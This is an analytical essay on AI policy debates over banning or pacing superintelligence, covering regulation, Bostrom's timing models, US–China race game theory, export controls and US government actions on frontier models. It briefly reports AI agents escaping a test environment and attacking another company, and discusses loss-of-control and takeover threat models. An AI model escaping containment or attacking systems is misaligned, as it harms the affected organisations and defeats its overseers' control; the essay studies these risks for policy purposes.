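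The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn repeats the joke but thinks it has become less true since California passed a law on frontier AI last year. A sandwich shop's customers can sue if the food makes them ill, but the city still inspects the kitchen, even though the shop could poison a few dozen people at most. Existing law is a reasonable answer to fraud and ordinary accidents, but a poor one to a disaster that can't be undone.

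### A law against something that does not exist

Some sceptics doubt that there is any danger for such a law to prevent. In August 2025 Sacks said that people who predicted doom had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and the companies kept overtaking one another (Fortune, 2025).

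He was right that no single company had pulled far ahead of the others, and none has since. But METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled came more than a year later, so his observation is now weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Even with competition, several companies may reach superintelligence at about the same time, each afraid to slow down.

Ball is sceptical in a different way. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is upwards of 80%, but he doubts that it would be "almost godlike". Intelligence alone can't solve some problems, he argues, because they require experiments, equipment and access to the physical world. The military, for example, replaces its hardware so slowly that some of its nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s. He also thinks an AI that wanted power would have little reason to fight for it, because violence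 is expensive and the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses. He would expect it to try to make an enormous amount of money instead.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* partly agrees, saying that being very clever isn't enough to do implausibly difficult things, which might include engineering a pandemic. But the commenter thinks that escaping from a developer's computers, persuading people and scheming are clearly not implausibly difficult. The July incident supports at least the point about escape, since agents far short of superintelligence got out of a test environment and attacked another company. And an AI that bought its power could be as hard to remove as one that seized it. Ball partly concedes this. He asked whether his own scenario would count as loss of control, and said he didn't know.

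Even someone who expects superintelligence has to say what a ban would forbid. Ball notes that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superintelligent in a narrow way. A statute against systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks would need a list of tasks, a human standard for each, and a test that an inspector could apply before the system existed. No one has written such a test, and a company's lawyers could probably challenge any test successfully.

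Legislatures often avoid this kind of problem by regulating something easier to measure. Speed limits, for example, set a number instead of defining dangerous driving. They catch some safe drivers and miss some dangerous ones, but most people think they are worth having. A limit on training compute could work the same way, and if it was high enough, it wouldn't affect specialised programs like AlphaFold.

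Any ban on superintelligence that officials could enforce would have to set its numerical limit well below whatever superintelligence turned out to require, so it would also forbid powerful models that were useful and harmless. Supporters of a ban don't always admit this, and they ought to defend banning that wider class of models.

### Rules written too early

"Regulation invites path dependency," Ball told 80,000 Hours, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. He argues that officials who write rules before they understand a technology will make mistakes, and that companies and agencies will then organise themselves around those mistakes. His example is open models, which anyone can download and run. They might turn out to be a good way to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but a law that restricted them now for safety reasons could rule out that option before anyone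 knew it was needed.

Opponents of early rules can cite the July attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to use those models to defend themselves. According to Roytburg, they fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead. No law required the safeguards, which the companies had built to prevent hacking. But a company can loosen a bad safeguard in an afternoon, while Congress might take years to amend one it had written into law.

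Krishnan's examples of bad regulation are the rules on nuclear power and Europe's cookie banners. He said that before this administration, no reactor had won approval for more than thirty years. That's wrong, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. But those were the first in more than three decades, so his point that approval is slow still holds.

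Ball also gives a democratic reason for waiting. In 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he says government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. This principle is attractive for most technologies, since nobody could have written sensible rules for social media in 1995, for example.

But waiting is only valuable if the government can still act on what it learns. If the first clear evidence that a system is uncontrollable is an actual loss of control, it will be too late to respond. Legislators can repeal a bad law, though slowly, or give it an expiry date at the start, but they can't undo an irreversible disaster. Progress may also now be too fast for a reactive government because, as discussed earlier, statutes take so long to pass.

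Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* tries to address both concerns. Its contributors aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry about counterproductive regulation. They therefore want any intervention to target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow progress as little as possible. Someone who shares Ball's fear of locking in mistakes could accept much of this, because the paper mostly recommends preparation for now, but would find a permanent ban much harder to accept.

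### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing".

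Whatever Anthropic's motives, rules can favor large companies, because complying often costs a large company and a small one about the same amount. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the figure Kahn reports for Anthropic in August, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A startup with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Roytburg similarly argues that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford the extensive testing and verification that Amodei and Altman advocate. Both men's companies also sell closed models, which compete with the open models that strict rules might drive out.

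In August Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and said the delays would handicap the United States against China.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Such exemptions mostly resolve the cost problem calculated above, since a startup would pay nothing until it was big enough to afford to comply. They don't help a company that has just crossed the threshold, which may be the one most likely to challenge the leaders.

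Kahn himself replies that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. That shows regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, and losing one competitor does more harm in an industry that has only a handful.

The regulatory capture argument is much weaker against a ban. A licensing system might protect Anthropic from competitors, but a prohibition on superintelligence would stop both Anthropic and its rivals from developing the technology they are racing to build. A cap on training compute could still help the leading companies by keeping others from overtaking them, though they would presumably prefer to win the race.

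Critics of regulation have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies. Krishnan invested in AI infrastructure as a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he entered government. Their arguments, like Amodei's, may still be right.

### What it would take to enforce a ban

In an August post that Kahn quotes, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Enforcing a ban would require an authority to decide which computing is legal and to inspect data centres. That authority would have a great deal of control over the economy, and perhaps over the only superintelligence project still allowed.

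A ban would be fairly easy to enforce at first, because the training run described earlier needed 100,000 chips for five weeks, and that many chips are hard to hide. But if researchers cut the computing required by two thirds every year, then after five years about 400 chips could do the same job in the same time, and they would fit in one room. To keep the ban working, the authorities would have to monitor far more buildings and eventually restrict research into algorithms, which is mostly people thinking and writing. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a pause holds until someone can build superintelligence on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it at all.

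He lists several other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security would push the work towards the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Development might move to less scrupulous places. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended instead of growing steadily. A temporary measure might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, particularly if development could not continue anywhere in the world.

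These dangers are plausible, but most of them depend on how long the ban lasts and whom it exempts. Kahn points out that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and moving nuclear material, without becoming a dictatorship. But capable models, unlike plutonium, get easier to make every year. The argument about state power is therefore a strong objection to an indefinite ban, but a much weaker one to a limit that expires after two or three years, while governments can still easily locate the chips.

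### What a delay would cost

The Associated Press notes that building AI has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term. Stocks slipped on the first morning of trading after Amodei called for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that excessive restrictions could drive capital out of the country, Benzinga reports.

A limit on training more powerful models wouldn't close the data centres that run today's models, but investors would probably withdraw some of their money because they are also paying for models they expect later. It is less clear how much this matters. Ball expects gross domestic product to be much higher in 2040 but doubts that human wellbeing will necessarily rise with it.

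Lives are a weightier consideration. Bostrom observes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives a longer expected life than never building it when

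(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This startling number depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on treating the last of them as being worth as much as the next. Most people don't think that way. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He also considers discounting, in which each year counts for slightly less than the one before. His formulas give these break-even risks:

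| Life expectancy if superintelligence goes well | All years count equally | Later years discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 45 years | 11% | 5% |

If superintelligence added only five years to the average life, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be close to the limit or well past it.

The choice between now and never is also not the one that governments face. Most of the proposals for limits are for a delay, during which researchers would make the technology safer. Bostrom's second model asks how long the delay should be. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, and m₁ the death rate after superintelligence. The best time to wait is

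t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's figures for the death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and with no discounting, the formula gives:

| Risk today | Safety work cuts it by 10% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 10% | No delay | 5 weeks | 19 months |
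| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

In the model behind the table, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. If the risk from AI is 10% and a year's work halves it, waiting removes five percentage points of risk and adds two and a half. If the work removes only a tenth of the risk, waiting removes one point and still adds two and a half, so it is better to go ahead.

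The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay, though, because Bostrom assumes that people with 40 years left on average face the same risk of death every year, when most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people now alive. With this rate in the formula, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by 20% a year is about five years instead of five weeks, so the corrected model supports pacing.

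Bostrom chose to leave future generations out of the model as well. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Under the rule given earlier, a one-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 100 billion future people count as much as the living, a reduction of 0.03 points is enough.

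Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily deploying AGI before it is perfectly safe, with a risk of a few percent, could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, since the world faces other dangers while it waits. The same model suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more, which is a concern if a few executives are making the decision.

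People will also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, though he recognises that they may not say so. Häggström, for example, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries about living to 65, but he finds Bostrom's argument for haste abhorrent.

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until a system exists, then pausing for perhaps some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the actual system. But this assumes that the system is safe while people are studying it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. His advice also requires somebody to enforce the pause. Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days. For a 10%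 risk that halves every year, the recommended pause is 19 months even in Bostrom's unadjusted model. A company that expects its rivals to carry on is unlikely to wait that long unless a law makes them all wait too.

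## The race with China as an argument

The race argument holds that a country must not restrain itself, because a rival would then take the lead. It starts from the fact that an American law can make every American company wait but can't bind a Chinese one.

Trump made this argument very briefly on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that America was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks, and complained that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen".

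Trump sounded more flexible in a *60 Minutes* interview on 8 November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), five days after his party lost both houses of Congress. The interviewer asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), Trump replied that the dangers were manageable, that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, and that "I don't mind guardrails". But he did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China does have rules on AI, though they mostly concern how AI is used. If Trump objects only to one-sided limits, he could accept limits that also bind China.

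The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

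Sacks applies the argument less consistently. He warns that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, but Superville and Tang report that he also told Amodei and other AI leaders they could simply agree among themselves not to develop superintelligence. He was probably questioning their sincerity. But if they took his advice, China would gain as much as it would from an American law.

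### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can show when the race argument works. Suppose that the United States and China each decide either to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. Winning alone is worth W, losing costs L, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one country races and p if both do. If both hold back, each scores 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. One country's average scores are then:

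| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | W − qD | (W − L)/2 − pD |
| Hold back | 0 | −L − qD |

Racing against a rival that holds back pays only if W is greater than qD.

Let W and L both be 10 and let D be 100. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the real ones. They give very different games depending on the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe | Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
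|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, p = 10% | Race | 5 | −10 |
| q = 5%, p = 10% | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| q = 20%, p = 25% | Race | −10 | −25 |
| q = 20%, p = 25% | Hold back | 0 | −30 |

When q is 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing scores 5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 rather than −15 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and score −10, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each country would gain by breaking it, so an agreement needs penalties or some other way to remove that gain.

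When q is 20%, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, because winning isn't worth the danger, but it should still race if it expects the rival to race. This is an assurance game, in which both countries would prefer that neither races, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

The required confidence can be surprisingly low. Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. If it does, holding back scores 10 points more than racing, and if it doesn't, holding back scores 5 points less. Holding back is the better choice when

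10 × t > 5 × (1 − t)

which means when t is above one third. But if q were 12% and p were 17%, the 10 in this formula would shrink to 2, and t would have to be above 71%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real contest is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. Some analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) seem to agree, and warn that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff". If so, what each government believes about the other would matter a great deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

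Much of the dispute over the race argument is about the value of q. With the numbers above, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when q passes 10%. Trump, who thinks the warnings are about things that won't happen, would put q near zero. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction would put q above that threshold, although he was estimating the risk in the world as it is, not the risk if only one country races.

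People also disagree about W, L and D. Someone who thinks life under Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction should race at almost any risk. The score of 0 for mutual restraint leaves out the cures and economic growth that both countries would give up by waiting.

A better version of the race argument is that the more careful country should win. Trump hinted at this when he said that winning would help with the risks. Suppose the risk would be 20% if China built superintelligence alone, but 15% if the United States also raced, because the United States might finish first and would take more care. If China is going to race anyway, the United States scores −30 by holding back and −15 by racing, so racing is both safer and more profitable.

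But officials in Beijing can make the same calculation about the United States. A country that fears losing also has a reason to cut back on the care that was supposed to justify its entry. Rendall and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. They add that even if both countries kept control of their AI, a race could start a war by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as "dead hand", because it feared a first strike. These dangers raise p and make it harder to believe that joining a race would lower the total risk.

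### The leader has less reason to hurry

Roussel and colleagues modify the simple game, which treats the two countries as equals, by letting one country be ahead. They call the careful option a moratorium, but it works more like pacing because a country that chooses it can still win. A country that races is more likely to finish first, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They chose 15% after looking at several surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

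Let C be the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. In slightly changed notation, a country should slow down alongside a careful rival if

C ≥ (A/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

and should slow down even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × A/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, and P is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). The last variable, σ, represents technological uncertainty, and a high value means that a small advantage in capability is less likely to decide the race. The formulas give these minimum values of C:

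| Situation | Slows down if the rival does | Slows down even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Neck and neck, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Neck and neck, A = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched countries that expect the winner to take everything will race unless C, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning, is at least 1.6. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility would put C far above 1.6, and probably above 8.9. But an official who thinks of losing control as an expensive industrial accident might put it below 1.

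The last two rows count against Trump's argument. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader slows down and the follower races. A clear leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the follower is tempted to cut corners because it is otherwise unlikely to catch up. So if the United States is well ahead, it has less reason than China to hurry. American officials could still worry that China would not match their restraint, and in this range of C they would be right.

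The model includes only two countries, each making a single decision as if it were one rational person. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder. They also assume that the careful option is perfectly safe, which makes it look better than it is. Two of the seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. But anyone can put different numbers into the formulas, and the leader will still have less reason than the follower to take risks.

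### Would the winner stay ahead?

"Whoever wins AI wins" is true only if coming first brings a large and lasting advantage. The most dramatic advantage would be the ability to disarm a rival. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that no warhead could get through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

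The lead might not last either. A model is a file, and a spy who copied it would save his country years of work. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests in the podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Ball's point about nuclear submarines also applies, since even a brilliant weapon design can't be used until a factory builds it. Sacks cited the leading companies' habit of overtaking one another as evidence against predictions of doom, but it is also evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage.

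The best reply is that automated AI research could change this. If progress speeds up, the same lead in months becomes a bigger lead in ability. With a six-month lead, a country's best models would have a time horizon 1.9 times as long as its rival's if horizons double every 196 days, and 3.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. At some point the leader's models might be improving themselves so quickly that the rival could no longer catch up by copying the leader's earlier ideas. The rival could still steal the latest model, however, and nobody knows how long a laboratory of automated researchers could keep its work secret from a determined government.

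Katzke and Futerman argue that this reply supports the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they say, then racing to build it greatly raises the risks of a war between great powers and of losing control of the system, and threatens liberal democracy even in the winning country. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack while it still could, and a system able to defeat the Chinese army could probably overpower the people who built it.

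That is a good argument that a person who sets W at its maximum should also set D very high. It is weaker evidence about q, because a very powerful system might still reliably obey. The value of q depends on the state of alignment research, and Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan yet for a superintelligence counts heavily against the race argument.

### How far ahead the United States is

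The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the beginning of 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap has varied considerably over that period and differs widely between tasks. Chinese models are good enough that Hugging Face relied on one to fight off the July attack.

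These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The two governments may therefore disagree about who is winning. A wrong estimate could be dangerous, because a country that thinks it is about to lose may take risks that its real position doesn't justify.

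The gap can also be measured in ways other than months. The United States has better access to advanced chips, which matter more if testing automated researchers' ideas requires them. China may be better at building power stations and factories, or at getting AI into ordinary businesses, which would matter more if Mallaby is right.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people want both an American lead and more safety work. The two are compatible, because a country seven months ahead could pause for seven months to make its systems safer and still be level with its rival when it started again.

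But it can use those seven months only once. They would cover two or three of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants after each new generation of models. Over the six generations that Häggström assumed, the waits could exceed the lead by 5 to 11 months, or by less if research continued during them. Seven months is also much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment. An American pacing law could probably start without Chinese cooperation, but unless the lead grew, Congress would eventually need that cooperation or have to accept falling behind.

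The lead is also useless for safety if nobody is willing to give up part of it to slow down. Trump wants to keep it. One defence of his position is that the United States should save its lead for the final stage of development, when Bostrom expects a pause to teach researchers the most, but that stage would be hard to recognise in time. A company whose models are suddenly improving every week will be under more pressure to continue than ever before, and a president who refused to give up a month of the lead when the danger seemed distant may not give up six months when superintelligence seems close.

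Coxon would rather have both countries slow down together than depend on a lead. He told American television that he hoped people in China working on the same technology would reach the same conclusion he had, and that it should be "easy to cooperate" on slowing down. "Easy" is optimistic, but if both countries slowed down, the one ahead would not have to give up its lead to gain time.

### Export controls

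A government that has no agreement with its rival can try to slow the rival down instead. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The reasoning is that if Chinese companies can't get enough computing power, the United States will stay ahead even if its own companies take more care.

For years, Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China and using them over the internet. The Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

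There is some evidence that losing this access would hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, but it isn't clear whether that would lead it to exaggerate the harm or play it down. A company that wanted the rule repealed might prefer to say that it made no difference.

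The controls have several weaknesses. A Chinese company could rent small amounts of computing from many suppliers, or hide its identity by using a foreign subsidiary. It could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, to copy some of an American model's abilities with much less computing than it took to develop them. Over a longer period, the controls give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, which gives the chipmakers money to improve them. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. The controls therefore probably delay China more over the next two years than they will ten years from now.

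They may also make an agreement harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger a country must see before it will join a mutual slowdown more than doubles, from 1.6 to 3.6, when the country falls from level with its rival to a 12% chance of winning. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to win rather than to be safe, since Trump has repeatedly said so. Taiwan makes this worse. The island, which China claims as its territory, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

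The controls may still be justified, because they give Washington something to bargain with. It could relax them in return for limits that both sides accept. The controls do more for safety as part of such a deal than as a way of winning the race, because a longer American lead reduces the risk only if American companies use the lead to slow down.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more alarming substitute for agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival were building a system that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project before it was finished. It might begin by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, then attack the data centre's computers or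 power supply, and bomb the building if nothing else worked. Since each country knows that the other can do this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which each country holds back from seeking dominance in AI because its rivals could sabotage its projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that something like it already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by being clear about what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

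The idea has a real attraction, which is that it doesn't require trust. It could even solve the prisoner's dilemma. Take the earlier game with q at 5%, where racing alone scores 5 and holding back against a racing rival scores −15. Suppose that sabotage stops the racing country with probability z, and that the conflict that follows costs each country K whether or not the sabotage works. The threat deters the racer only if

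K > 5 × (1 − z)

and the other country gains by carrying it out only if

K < 15 × z

If sabotage works half the time, K has to be between 2.5 and 7.5. A smaller conflict wouldn't deter the racer, and a larger one would do the attacker more harm than it could expect to prevent. If sabotage works less than a quarter of the time, no value of K satisfies both conditions.

A nuclear war would be far outside this range, in a game where the worst possible catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage therefore has to be damaging enough to work but restrained enough not to escalate. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks could achieve this, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*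 (2025).

Cold War deterrence was also simpler because each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could have mistaken for anything else. A country that wants to stop a superintelligence has to strike before the system exists, relying on what its spies report about a training run. From outside, a dangerous run may look much like the training of an ordinary commercial model. The country may therefore start a war over an ordinary model, or wait for certainty and act too late.

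A government might still attempt sabotage, though. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage may therefore make a race more dangerous without being certain enough to prevent it. To make the threat reliable, the two governments would need a shared idea of which projects were intolerable and some way to show that their other projects were not, which would mean negotiating much of a treaty.

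## What the US government has done

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI down, but in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. American AI companies are therefore less free than Trump's speeches suggest. But nearly all federal intervention so far concerns who may use a finished model, and companies don't need permission to try to build superintelligence.

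### The June order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, grew out of a worry about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order's full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
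2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Companies may submit the model itself, but the order doesn't mention training plans, safety documents or notice of a large training run. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. A company can decline at any step. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

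The president's advisers disagreed about how much to ask for. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Trump withdrew the order at the last minute, and Sacks led an attempt to stop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two White House officials then revived it.

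Even if every company took part, the order would do little about superintelligence. The NSA's threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at hacking wouldn't count. The government may also learn of a model only after its developer has started using it. Dave Kasten, one of the policy specialists Transformer quotes, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the resulting framework leaves out open models, so anyone can publish a powerful open model without showing it to the government first.

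### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the White House had to use export-control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law.

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access, probably because an online company can't easily tell which customers are foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

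Officials feared that people could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way to do this. It calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold. But officials were only ten days into the 60 that the order had given them to write a test, and a government that learns of a dangerous flaw can't always wait until its test is ready.

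On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the same charge in October on the legal site Lawfare. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He reasons that OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just watched officials take a rival's product off the market. If a company may lose its product by refusing, a request has much the same effect as an order. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets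 it early and when the public can have it, which are the main jobs of a licensing agency.

People on the right have said much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

The charge rests on one forced withdrawal and one request, which is weak evidence of a permanent system. Just Security, an online law journal, adds that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme by order without a statute authorizing it. But the Commerce Department used a statute that Congress had written for other purposes, and nothing prevents the department from using it again.

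A proper licensing law would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that it was still withholding details. Companies may therefore have much of the burden of a licence without its protections. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could secretly favour one company. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the government imposed the controls.

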